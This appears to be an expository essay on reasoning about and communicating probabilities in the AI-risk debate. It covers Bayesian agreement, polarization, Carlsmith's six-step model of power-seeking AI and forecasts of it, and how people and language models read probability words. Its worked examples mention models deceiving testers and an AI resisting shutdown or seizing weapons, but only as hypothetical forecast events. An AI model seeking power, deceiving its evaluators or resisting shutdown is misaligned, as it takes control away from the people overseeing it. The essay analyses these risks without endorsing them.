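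Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree, as an example adapted from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and the claim is that the number is 1 or 4. Maya learns only whether it is in the lower or the upper half. Tom learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1. Maya knows that it is 1 or 2, so her credence in the claim is 1/2. Tom knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, but Tom does not know that Maya knows his. As far as he can tell, the number might be 3. Maya would then know only that it was 3 or 4, so she could not tell whether Tom's credence was 1/3 or 1.

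Tom and Maya now share their probabilities. Tom announces 1/3, which makes it public that the number is not 4. Maya answers that she is still at 1/2. If the number were 3, she would have known it after Tom's announcement and dropped to 0, so Tom rules out 3 and moves to 1/2, in agreement with Maya.

Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that on the order of 1/ε² bits of conversation are enough for two people with a common prior to bring their estimates within ε of each other with high probability. Halving ε raises that number about fourfold, but the number does not depend on how much the two people know. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, they can take turns stating their estimates, each revising after hearing the other, without exchanging their evidence.

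Agreement reached in this way can leave evidence unused. Suppose Tom instead learns whether the number is odd or even. He and Maya now both have a credence of 1/2, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's figure. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the number exactly. Similarly, two people who both assign a 10% probability to AI catastrophe may still have a lot to learn from each other's evidence.

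People who argue about AI do not satisfy Aumann's assumptions. They have no common prior, because they start with different views about how often new technologies turn out badly and how well governments cope. They also rarely have common knowledge of each other's credences. Kent's colleagues on the Board of National Estimates did not know each other's odds until he asked. Publishing the numbers helps, but two people's p(doom) figures may refer to different events, and a figure may serve partly to show loyalty to a group. Tom will not treat Maya's 20% as information about the world if he suspects that she says it to fit in. The theorem also requires each person to believe that the other reasons correctly, which opponents in this debate often doubt.

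### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Shared evidence may not lead people to similar beliefs, because they may differ about what it indicates. This weakens economists' usual justification for assuming a common prior, which is that people who see enough of the same evidence should end up with similar beliefs, whatever they believed at first.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two people who reason perfectly can move in opposite directions on the same evidence. This can happen only if they disagree about how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, because otherwise they have the same likelihood ratio. They can disagree about this if a third factor also affects the evidence and they have different beliefs about that factor. In one example, a patient has either Disease 1 or Disease 2, and a test shows high cholesterol,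 which is most probable with Disease 1 and low blood sugar, or with Disease 2 and high blood sugar. Two doctors who accept all of this but have different guesses about the patient's blood sugar can therefore move towards different diagnoses.

Suppose the chance of high cholesterol is 90% in those two combinations and 10% in the others. Dr A gives Disease 1 a 60% chance and low blood sugar an 80% chance. For her, high cholesterol is 74% likely under Disease 1 and 26% likely under Disease 2, a ratio of about 2.8, so seeing it raises her credence in Disease 1 to 81%. Dr B starts at 40% for Disease 1 and 20% for low blood sugar. His ratio is the inverse, about 0.35, so his credence falls to 19%. More cholesterol tests would not bring them close to agreement, but measuring the blood sugar could. If they find it low, both should use a ratio of 9 for the cholesterol result, which brings their credences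 to 93% and 86%.

A 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous is closer to the AI debate. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have regarded breakdowns as inevitable and containment as the mark of a safe plant, while the opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. Maya and Tom could do the same with their report, since he notices that the testers caught the model and she notices that it tried. An estimate of how many such attempts testers miss would help them, and it plays the same part here as the patient's blood sugar.

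The third factor can also be the reliability of the source. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies with opposite conclusions about whether it deters crime, and each side became more convinced of its own view. Jern and colleagues describe two people, Alice and Bob, who could do this without any error of reasoning. Each thinks that most experts hold the opposite view and that researchers tend to find what they expect, so each discounts the unwelcome study as biased. In the paper's model, Alice's credence rises from 80% to about 88% and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%. *Polarization and disagreement* notes that small differences in trust can grow into large differences of opinion in this way. Someone who thinks AI safety researchers exaggerate risks will read mixed findings differently from someone who thinks AI companies conceal risks.

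Jern and colleagues say the results of these experiments don't prove that the participants were irrational, but they don't claim that the participants were rational. When they filled in the probabilities at random in the kinds of model that permit divergence, it occurred in only about 5% to 12% of trials.

The philosopher Dorst points out a further limit in *Rational Polarization*. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's credence must equal her best estimate of what it will be later. If Maya is at 20% and thinks there is an even chance that next month's report will take her to 30%, she must expect to fall to 10% otherwise. If she expects to rise whatever the report contains, she should already be higher. But Dorst notes in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people can often use the company they keep to predict which way their opinions will drift. He thinks such predictable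 polarisation can be rational, but only if one gives up the standard assumptions. Anyone who keeps those assumptions cannot use the two doctors to excuse a sceptic who knows in advance that every AI incident will leave him more sceptical.

Even a great deal of shared evidence may not settle a disagreement. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies two people who watch the same endless series of signals. If both know exactly how often each signal occurs in each possible state of the world, they will eventually agree. But the paper proves that an arbitrarily small doubt about those frequencies can be enough to leave them far apart forever.

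Suppose Maya and Tom see thousands of test results and learn that 70% of new models try to deceive their testers. Maya thinks a rate of 70% is ten times more probable if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Tom thinks it is slightly more probable if AI isn't heading for catastrophe, because a high rate may mean that the tests have become very sensitive. They would agree about what another thousand tests will show, but those results would only make them surer of the 70% rate, and they would still disagree about the danger.

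A worrying signal can make someone less worried. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country will suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere they look, they will start to doubt their instruments.

How much this matters for AI is less clear. The proof shows that some small doubts have this effect, but not that all do. People can still reach agreement if they treat surprising frequencies as extremely improbable, as they would under a bell curve. The result also concerns an unlimited supply of signals, and the same paper shows that when the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs become very close and stay that way for a long time before diverging again. People arguing about AI have far less evidence than that, and ordinary disagreement about what each test result indicates is a bigger risk for them.

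### Carlsmith's six steps

A causal model sets out what would have to happen for the main event to occur, so people can find the step on which they disagree. The best-known one in this debate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The model concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives a credence for each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

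Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own credences. Ten gave figures that fit the six steps, though one skipped the last. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | His running product | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters' median |
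|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
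| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50% to 98% | 40% |

Carlsmith's total is therefore about 5%. He calls his figures unstable. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he had changed.

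The reviewers' totals ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who used a different set of steps. Neel Nanda, who on another occasion declined to tell an interviewer his probability, gave a figure for every step and a total of 9%. The reviewers gave these credences between 2021 and 2023, and some may well have changed their minds since, but the figures for individual steps still provide information that the totals leave out.

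Leopold Aschenbrenner's total was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's. He gave the same credences as Carlsmith for incentives, for the difficulty of alignment (making a system's goals safe) and for trillion-dollar damage, but they differed on the other three premises. Carlsmith was 2.6 times as confident that such systems would arrive by 2070, twice as confident that the damage would grow into a loss of all human power, and 1.9 times as confident that this loss would be a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these factors account for the roughly tenfold difference. Aschenbrenner thought the values of uncorrected AI systems might differ only subtly from human ones and could even be better, so part of his disagreement with Carlsmith was about ethics.

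The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave a total of 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought such systems had a 10% chance of arriving by 2070 but that, if people built and deployed them with alignment still unsolved, trillion-dollar damage was 95% likely. The engineer put those probabilities at 90% and 10%. If such systems appeared tomorrow, Wallace's total should rise roughly tenfold and the engineer's should hardly change.

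The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises, so their 1% doesn't reflect a general scepticism about AI risk. Multiplying their medians gives about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage, against his 14%. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen after such damage. He gave a 40% chance that it would end in the loss of all human power, and they gave 5%. They also doubted that this loss would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely a question for philosophy rather than forecasting. Studying whether societies recover from large failures would therefore help settle the dispute much more than a better estimate of when powerful AI will arrive.

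Locating the disagreement did not remove it. The superforecasters had read Carlsmith's report, and he changed his estimate only slightly after reading their reviews. He found few of their arguments persuasive, did not know how far to trust their record on such long-range questions, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He still accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little. Higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so, for the reason Dorst gives, lower ones had to make him less confident.

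Narrower claims are easier to test than broad premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) puts Carlsmith's premises beside a closely related list and looks for evidence on each item, such as whether capable systems develop goals that conflict with human ones and whether systems with such goals seek power. Carlsmith says his premises are too imprecise for real forecasting. Two reviewers who both gave 80% for "strong incentives" may have interpreted the phrase differently.

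### Does multiplying many steps bias the answer?

Moderate disagreements compound over several steps. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% chance arrives at 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. Someone who gives each step 60% arrives at 5%, although both think every step is more likely than not. Even a change from 65% to 70% on each step raises the total by more than half, from about 7.5% to 11.8%.

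Critics say that this makes the method untrustworthy and that its answers tend to be too low. Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, he uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies an overall chance of about 1.6%. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

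Trump's success is only weak evidence that Silver's estimate was wrong, since events with a 1.6% chance sometimes happen. The comparison with the markets is stronger evidence. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated the probabilities of the later stages using the beliefs he had at the start. Silver should have asked what he would believe about Trump and the voters after seeing Trump win the early contests.

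Suppose, as an invented example, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Before anything has happened, every step has a 60% chance, so a forecaster who treats the steps as unrelated will multiply the six chances together and get about 5%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, and the chance of the next step rises to 75%. The chance that all six steps happen is 53% if alignment is hard and almost zero if it is easy, so the correct total is about 27%, more than five times the forecaster's figure.

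People may also hesitate to give a step 95%, because they have heard so much about overconfidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that anyone who refuses to give such high figures can drive the apparent probability of anything towards zero by adding steps. And the event may happen without one of the steps. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that Carlsmith treated his six-step scenario as roughly the whole risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith accepts in the report that his total is a lower bound, and says he would add a percentage point or two for paths on which some premise is false.

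The usual reply is that the probability that A, B and C all happen always equals P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), so if the answer is too low, someone has put in the wrong numbers or left out a path. Carlsmith adds that a forecaster who gives one overall figure can also be biased, because she may not notice how many things have to happen. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it in terms of things turning out well. These checks are weak, as he partly admits, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep all his figures consistent.

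The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many alternative routes to an event can make it look far too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, the event has about a 40% chance of happening. If each route's true chance is 1%, the event's chance is under 10%, and few people can tell 1% from 5% by intuition.

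Soares argued in his review that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If humanity must succeed at six separate tasks, each with a 60% chance of success, its chance of survival is about 5%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe made catastrophe look unlikely in the same way. A forecaster can therefore do both calculations, listing what catastrophe would require and, separately, what safety would require, and check whether the two results add up to 100%. She can also compare her product with the probability she would have given directly. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave six credences that multiply to about 44%, but his overall credence was 65%. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and anyone arguing with him would need to know which figure he stood by.

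### Conditional trees

Carlsmith chose his steps to cover the whole path to catastrophe. People who want to make progress in a dispute may prefer questions that we can answer soon, and a conditional tree is a diagram for finding them. It begins with the main claim and adds an event that people can observe earlier. The forecaster gives a credence in that event, then a credence in the main claim if the event happens and another if it does not. Each branch can then lead to a further question, and the best one may differ between branches.

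A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecaster's probability a lot. Suppose Maya, whose estimate is still 20%, considers three events that could happen within five years.

| Event | Her credence in the event | Credence in catastrophe if it happens | If it does not | Average movement in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI clearly speeds up economic growth | 50% | 21% | 19% | 1 |
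| An AI system resists shutdown for a month | 40% | 38% | 8% | 14 |
| An AI system seizes a country's nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 90% | 19.9% | 0.1 |

The nuclear event would change her view most, but it is too unlikely to be worth waiting for. Growth would be easy to measure but would hardly affect her view. The question about resisting shutdown is worth asking. For her credences to be consistent, the two conditional credences in each row, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, must average 20%.

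The choice is harder for two people. Tom gives the resisted shutdown a 2% chance. If it happens, he will raise his credence in the disputed claim to 30% and Maya will be at 38%, so they will nearly agree. If it does not happen, he will fall to about 0.4%, and they will be nearly as far apart as before, with Maya's odds still about twenty times his. An onlooker who trusts them equally would also learn more if the event happened. Maya thinks it twenty times as probable as Tom does, so its occurrence would favour her model over his by a factor of 20. Its absence would favour Tom's model by a factor of only 0.98/0.6, or about 1.6.

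There may be no question that matters to both sides. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together, the questions most informative to each group were fairly distinct. In that case, each side can use a tree to find what would change its own mind, though the answer may not change the other side's view.

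### What a forecast assumes about human action

Several of the questions above depend on what people do. Carlsmith's credence of 65% in trillion-dollar damage includes a guess about that. Much of the remaining 35% comes from his expectation that smaller failures will come first and that companies and governments will respond to them. He thinks they might recall products, pass laws and ban whole classes of system, and notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. But he is pessimistic about international cooperation, and points out that an AI system might behave well until it is too late to correct it. His reviewers disagreed sharply about warnings. The anonymous engineer was optimistic about them, while Soares thought people would respond badly even if they got them. Nanda wanted warnings to be a separate variable in the argument.

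Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk of catastrophe is 30% without strict safeguards and 5% with them, and disagree only about how likely governments are to adopt the safeguards. One thinks governments will probably adopt them, with a chance of 80%, so her overall credence in catastrophe is 10%. The other puts that chance at 20%, so his is 25%.

A published forecast may itself change what governments do. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% without safeguards and 5% with them, and the chance that officials adopt the safeguards is always twice the published risk. If a forecaster publishes 30%, the chance of safeguards becomes 60% and the true risk falls to 15%. If she publishes 15%, the chance of safeguards is only 30% and the true risk is 22.5%. Only 20% remains correct after she publishes it. Nobody can predict officials' reactions this precisely, so a forecaster does better to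 publish the two conditional figures, which don't depend on whether anyone listens to her. If governments adopt the safeguards and no catastrophe follows, critics cannot fairly count her 30% as a failed prediction, because it applied only without safeguards.

The wording of the condition still needs care. Suppose that governments ban the most capable systems after every serious accident and at no other time. An accident raises the risk of catastrophe to 40%, and the ban then halves it to 20%. Without an accident, there is no ban and the risk is 2%. A forecaster must therefore put the probability of catastrophe at 20% given a ban and 2% given no ban. An official who compares these figures will conclude that bans are dangerous, even though each one halves the risk. To learn the effect of a ban, the official needs to ask how likely catastrophe would be in the same situation with and without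 one. Governments will take only one of these courses, so nobody will be able to check the forecast for the other.

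## Experiments on what readers take probability words to mean

Kent found out that his colleagues disagreed about "serious possibility" by asking each of them for a number. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, describes a later, much larger survey of 240 analysts in the US intelligence agencies and 63 officials on policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts matched each of 41 expressions to a multiple of 10% from 0 to 100%, unless they thought that no number fitted. The officials answered a shorter version. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus meaning if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer. Sixteen expressions passed, including "probably", "likely" and "unlikely".

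More than a decade after the Yugoslav estimate, the analysts and officials who wrote and read such documents still did not agree on what its central phrase, "serious possibility", meant. The analysts' most common answer was 60%, close to the 65% Kent had meant, and the officials' was 70%. But only about half of each group came within 10 points of its own most common answer, and the main spread on Wark's graph runs from 25% to 95%.

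Even where there was a consensus, policy officials usually gave somewhat lower numbers than analysts. The most common figure for "highly likely" was 90% among analysts and 80% among officials. For "undoubtedly", it was 100% and 90%. An official reading an analyst's warning could therefore think the event about ten percentage points less likely than the analyst meant.

Only one of the 303 respondents refused to give any numbers, though Wark admits that people who disliked the idea may have thrown the questionnaire away. He also tested some of the expressions in sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed, and the most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the expressions alone. Respondents agreed much less about a sentence with several hedges, in which comments "suggest" that changes "may well" be smaller than a speech "might indicate". Only about four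 in ten came within 10 points of the most common answer.

### Central values and spread

In the best-known early academic study of this kind, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) also asked respondents to give a number for each phrase on a list, and "likely" averaged 72%. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled that study with later ones to get average values for 115 phrases. The pooled averages are approximate because some of the studies asked for percentages, others asked for ranges, and one used a seven-point scale. The table compares some of these averages with the answers of Wark's analysts.

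| Expression | Analysts' most common answer (Wark) | Analysts within 10 points of it | Pooled average (Duan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| Highly probable | 90% | 83% | 90% |
| Probable, probably | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% | 66% |
| Better than even | 60% | 78% | 58% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | no figure |
| May | 50% | 73% | 50% |
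| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 38% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The average values readers give to probability words are fairly stable across studies. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) combined 20 studies of 52 expressions, whose respondents included students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly across groups and ways of asking, and Mosteller and Youtz thought an official code might be built on them. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, likewise found that physicians, medical students and other health professionals gave almost the same median values for 12 expressions. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Vogel and colleagues found reasonably consistent values for 35 expressions, rising in a roughly straight line, but they warned that the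 underlying studies differed considerably from one another.

Averages can be stable even when individuals disagree. If half the doctors in a hospital read a probability word as 20% and half as 80%, and the nurses split the same way, both groups average 50%. A patient who asks one doctor and one nurse what the word means has an even chance of getting answers 60 points apart. This matters for arguments about AI, where one person interprets another's sentence and either may be far from the average.

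### Why "possible" does worst

Mosteller and Youtz named "possible" as an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. The answers tend to form two clusters, one near zero and the other near 50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and machines express doubt, gives a range of 17% to 89% and an average of 42%, but an average between two clusters describes very few of the people who answered.

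One reason is that Kent wanted to reserve the word for a strict sense, to which he gave a range of 10% to 90%. Wark's survey recorded only one figure per answer and replaced a range with its midpoint, so it would have recorded an analyst who marked Kent's range as answering 50%. Some of the 50s in the table may therefore come from people who meant that the word carries no particular odds.

Other people may not be thinking of a percentage. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) studied which outcomes people associate with such words and found that "possible" goes with the top of the range. A student who says that 90 marks are possible often means that 90 is about the most she can hope for. Someone who calls human extinction through AI possible may similarly be naming the most extreme outcome she takes seriously, and a listener who interprets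 this as 40% is adding a number she didn't have in mind.

Phrases that deny impossibility have the same problem. In the pooled figures, "can't rule out entirely" averages about 37% and "non-negligible chance" 60%, though each average comes from only 27 ratings. If a researcher calls the risk of a catastrophe non-negligible because she puts it at 2% and thinks that is far too high, some readers could easily believe that she expects the catastrophe to happen.

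### What shifts a word's meaning

In experiments published in 1986, Wallsten and colleagues found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. A "possible" delay sounds more probable on a railway line that runs late every other day than on one that is nearly always punctual. Readers seem to combine what the speaker said with the event's base rate, meaning how often such events happen.

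This is usually sensible, and it works best when everyone knows the base rate. AI catastrophe has no base rate, so each reader has to rely on her own prior belief. Suppose Maya puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Tom puts it at 1%, and both read that an expert considers it "a real possibility". Maya might take this to mean 30% and Tom might take it to mean 3%, so both would think the expert roughly agreed with them. If the expert had given the number she had in mind, at least one of them would have been surprised.

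Severity also affects how people interpret probability words. Bonnefon and Villejoubert found in 2006 that people read "possible" as more likely when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, although the two were equally common. Ulmer and colleagues link this to politeness. Speakers hedge more when the consequences are serious, and listeners allow for it. For example, a patient who hears that a tumour is "possible" may suspect the doctor of breaking the news gently. Readers may also prefer to overestimate a grave danger because underestimating it would do them more harm.

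Readers will therefore probably infer a higher probability when an AI researcher writes "a catastrophe is possible" than when another writes "a delay is possible", even if both have 10% in mind. This brings readers closer to the first researcher's credence if she was softening her view, but makes them overshoot if she meant exactly what an official scale specifies. Human extinction is also extremely rare, however, and readers assign lower probabilities to the same word when the event is rare. Researchers isolated the effect of severity by comparing events with equal base rates, so we can't tell from that comparison which effect is stronger for an event that is both extremely severe and unprecedented.

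Phrases also differ in direction. "There is a small chance that AI will wipe out humanity" draws attention to the possibility that it will, while "It is somewhat doubtful that AI will wipe out humanity" draws attention to the possibility that it won't. The pooled averages for "small chance" and "somewhat doubtful" are 29% and 30%, so readers would on average take about the same number from both sentences. Yet the first sounds like a reason to act, while the second sounds reassuring. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun studied this in the 1990s and concluded that a phrase's direction can work as an implicit recommendation.

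"Unlikely" points away from the event, while "a small chance" points toward it, and the pooled average for "unlikely" is also lower, at 20%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that "likely" was closer to 50% than "unlikely" was, and that the same held for most such pairs of positive and negative words. The pooled averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only about 85%. If an author writes that an AI disaster is unlikely, the average reader will infer a risk of about 20%. If the author writes instead that things are likely to turn out fine, the average reader will infer a 66% chance of safety, which leaves 34% for disaster.

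### The official scales

Several institutions have tried to standardize the meanings, as Kent did with his table. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) specifies which words analysts should use for which probabilities. British intelligence has a "probability yardstick", and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale.

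| ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
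| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The scales define the same words differently. An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" to an American analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The British yardstick has gaps between its ranges, so a British analyst has no phrase for a credence of 38%. The scales are also of little use to people who argue about very small risks. Estimates of 4% and 0.04% are both a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, although the first is a hundred times the second, and disagreements of about that size are common in the debate about extinction from AI.

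Some of the ranges also conflict with ordinary usage. Readers put "unlikely" at about 20% on average, which is below the entire British range, and "very likely" at about 85%, which is below the IPCC's minimum. The British choice of "realistic possibility" is even odder, because readers agree least on what "possible" and similar words mean.

ICD 203 and the IPCC both distinguish confidence from likelihood. The IPCC has a second set of terms, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", for the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. These precautions help only if readers notice whether a term expresses confidence or likelihood.

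### Do readers follow the scales?

In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms on readers. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave the lowest and highest probabilities the authors might have meant, and a best estimate. One group had no guidance, another could look at the IPCC's conversion table at any time, and a third saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)".

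Readers who saw only words pulled the meanings towards the middle of the scale, so "very likely" came out too low and "very unlikely" too high. Compared with both other groups, readers who saw the numbers in the sentence gave best estimates that fell inside the official ranges more often and shifted less towards 50%, and they gave narrower ranges. Budescu and colleagues later repeated the test with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, and the numbers helped again. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports the same improvement with the probability terms used in American intelligence.

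An experiment published in 2021 found that a table defining probability words can fail badly even when readers have just seen it. The researchers showed about 1,200 adults in the United States and Canada NATO's list of terms, on which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. Most saw the numbers as well as the words. The participants then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The forecast gave the word alone, the word with its range, or only the range.

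When participants saw only the word, their median best estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". They did much better when the sentence included the range, and the range alone worked as well as the word and range together. Including the numbers in the table beforehand made no reliable difference to the best estimates. Participants who chose to look at the table again just before answering did better with the word-only forecasts, but not as well as those whose forecasts included the range.

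The median of 50% partly reflects people who answered 50% because they did not know what else to say. Participants who saw only a word were more than six times as likely to answer 50% as those who saw only numbers, and about one in ten gave 50% with no range around it, as if the word had no numerical meaning for them. Without the 50% answers, the medians for both words fell within their official ranges, though the estimates were still closer to the middle than those of people who saw only numbers. The forecast may also have suggested 50% to anyone with no other number to go on, because it said that half of the civilians would survive or, in another version, that half would die. Whether the forecast described survivors or deaths made no difference.

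Putting a probability word beside a number can mislead readers. In a 2016 study of information about a cancer treatment, readers overestimated the risk of side effects when they saw a figure such as "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when the word "common" appeared next to the figure. Readers may also misread a range. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines "likely", but a reader could easily take it for the analyst's own uncertainty about the event, when the analyst may be quite sure that the chance is 85%. An author who wants to convey a credence of 85% does better to write "85%", and one who finds anything between 5% and 20% reasonable does better to write that range.

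### The case for words

The experiments favour numbers because they measure how well a reader recovers a number, but speakers often have no precise number in mind. Ulmer and colleagues argue that people can rarely compute exact probabilities, and that an imprecise word then fairly represents an imprecise belief. A precise-looking figure can mislead. Listeners usually understand "50%" as approximate, because people round, but "52%" suggests a measurement. Listeners who are uncomfortable with numbers may misunderstand either figure.

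Probability words are also easier to produce than numbers, and speakers generally prefer them, while listeners prefer numbers. Doctors and intelligence analysts are partial exceptions, and speakers in such fields favour numbers more as the stakes rise. Hedging can also protect a speaker's credibility. In experiments on trust, confident people were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedged held up better.

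Some probability words work well enough for ordinary purposes. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, found five terms that both laypeople and health professionals interpreted reliably, and used them to build a visual scale for patients. A patient deciding whether to take a common painkiller probably loses little if she takes "unlikely" to mean 15% when her doctor meant 20%.

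The case for words is weaker in a dispute about AI catastrophe. A speaker can express the imprecision that Ulmer and colleagues want to preserve by saying "about 10%" or giving a credence interval, and the listener then knows how vague the speaker's belief is. If the speaker says "possible", the listener can't tell whether the belief is vague or only the word is.

### How language models read probability words

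Many people now learn what a report says from a language model's summary, so the probability words they read are often generated by a model from those in the report. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and several small models whose weights are public. They asked each model ten times to give each of 11 expressions a probability from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages.

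On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did, and their values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were very close to the human ones. They gave most other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. In this comparison, the values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% for people and about 96% for the models. The upward shift seemed a little larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues consider this difference only suggestive.

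"Possible" was again the most problematic word. The models' estimates averaged about 51%, against 37% for people, and varied more from model to model than for any other word. A user who asks a model to turn "extinction is possible" into a percentage could therefore get a figure well above what many human readers would give, and far above what the author meant if she meant only that extinction was not impossible.

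Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. For "possible", several of OpenAI's larger models that had given nearly the same number each time began to vary, perhaps because their reasoning now led them to different senses of the word. The explanations also revealed that one smaller model, asked about "almost certain", sometimes misread the question, estimating how likely anyone would be to type its text, and answered 1%.

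Petridis and colleagues then gave each model a number, asked it for a matching word, and in a separate query asked for the number that went with that word. GPT-5.5's second number was off from the original by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. A model that always answered 50 would have been off by 25 points on average, and four of the small models did worse than that. The larger models' errors are tolerable for a number like 60% but much more serious for the small probabilities in the AI debate. If one model summarizes 1% as "very unlikely" and a second turns the phrase back into 6%, the stated risk has increased sixfold.

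These tests used words on their own, but in a real document a word is attached to a claim, which a model may already believe or disbelieve. Belem and colleagues (2024) gave models statements about which a speaker had expressed some degree of confidence, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's, but they gave the same phrase a higher number when they believed the statement was true than when they believed it was false, so their answers partly reflected their own beliefs instead of the speaker's. People did this too, though much less.

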